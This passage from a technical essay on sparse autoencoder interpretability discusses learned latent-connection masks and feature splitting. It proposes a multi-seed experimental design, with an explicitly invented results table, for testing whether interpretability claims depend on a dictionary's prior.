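where W₁ holds the earlier decoder directions and E₂ the later encoder rows. If an entry of V is 0.5, an earlier latent with strength 2 raises the later latent's score by 1. Training multiplies V by a mask of zeros and ones and penalises the number of ones. Unlike the random mask in an Expander SAE, this mask is learned, and it limits which latents can affect each other instead of which coordinates they use. The method still takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it leaves that part of the computation unexplained.

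Many of the connections were readable. A latent for news about companies and countries drew on latents for business words, country names and news outlets. Another fired on capitalised words after "of" and drew mainly on latents for "of". But it had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to be for "of" in different contexts. The method did not find the single "of" direction that mattered for this computation.

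Two priors probably work against each other here. The penalty on connections favours one general "of" latent, because a later latent would then need only one connection. The limit on active latents favours several specialised ones, as it does in other cases of feature splitting. The author suggests using Matryoshka dictionaries to reduce splitting, but notes an argument that a network may use both broad and specific directions. A dictionary that contained both could count their shared part twice.

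The claim that this latent depends on a preceding "of" could well survive a new dictionary, especially if researchers group the 169 inputs into one, but the claim that it depends on 169 separate features probably would not. Nobody has tested either claim with a second seed. The evidence is also preliminary because many latents never fired, reconstruction was poor, and the author doubts that the circuits offer much more insight than the largest connections between standard SAEs.

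### A test that could decide a case

Chanin's comparison of four variants, with three seeds each, comes closest to the experiment this question needs. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded noise, and on nine scores a different variant did best with each seed. But the variants differed in one minor setting, and the experiment compared scores instead of latents or conclusions.

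In a more decisive test, researchers would choose one claim in advance and check it with at least two priors. The claim could be that a model tracks whether the subject is plural and uses this to choose the verb. The researchers would fix a rule for picking the relevant latents, such as the five that best separate singular from plural subjects in a set of practice sentences. They would then remove these latents on new sentences and measure how much the model's preference for the correct verb falls. The claim would pass if the fall exceeded a preset size and was much larger than the fall from removing other latents that fire equally often.

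Each prior needs several seeds, with independent starting weights and data orders. Three are too few. Six dictionaries can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the true division would show the largest difference by chance one time in ten. With five seeds per prior there are 126 ways, and the chance falls below 1%. Training this many dictionaries is practical, since each of Chanin's 12 SAEs took about three hours on one high-end processor.

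The dictionaries should also match in width, sparsity and reconstruction error. If dictionaries with one prior always reconstruct worse, researchers can add ordinary SAEs that have been weakened until their error is the same.

To find out how much overlap arises by chance, researchers can shift each latent's firing pattern along the text by a random number of tokens and repeat the matching. The shift preserves how often the latent fires and how its firings cluster, but breaks any link to the content.

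Finally, researchers can add artificial features to the real activations, with known directions and firing times. Some of these features should fit the prior and others should not. Comparing dictionaries at equal reconstruction quality can't replace this step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs can improve their reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the planted features.

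### An invented example

Suppose researchers compare ordinary TopK SAEs with SAEs that have a random mask of 50 coordinates per latent, using five seeds for each and a new mask for every masked run. This gives ten pairs of runs within each design and 25 pairs across designs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents shared by two ordinary runs | 60% | 60% |
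| Latents shared by two masked runs | 50% | 50% |
| Latents shared by one run of each | 52% | 22% |
| Latents shared after random shifts | 4% | 4% |
| Planted features found, ordinary | 80% | 80% |
| Planted features found, masked | 77% | 77% |
| Runs in which the claim passes, ordinary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Runs in which the claim passes, masked | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In the first outcome, the overlap between designs is no lower than the masked seed baseline, so the mask has no clear effect on the latents. The claim about plural subjects holds with either design.

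In the second outcome, the overlap between designs is far below both seed baselines, so the mask changes the latents. The masked SAEs find nearly as many planted features, so they are probably not just worse at learning. The claim also seems to depend on the prior. However, a split as uneven as five against one would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so a few more seeds would be worthwhile. Until then, the researchers should limit the claim to ordinary TopK dictionaries or test it without a dictionary, for example by removing a direction that a linear probe finds. If the claim had passed in all ten runs despite the 22% overlap, the mask would have changed the latents but not the conclusion.
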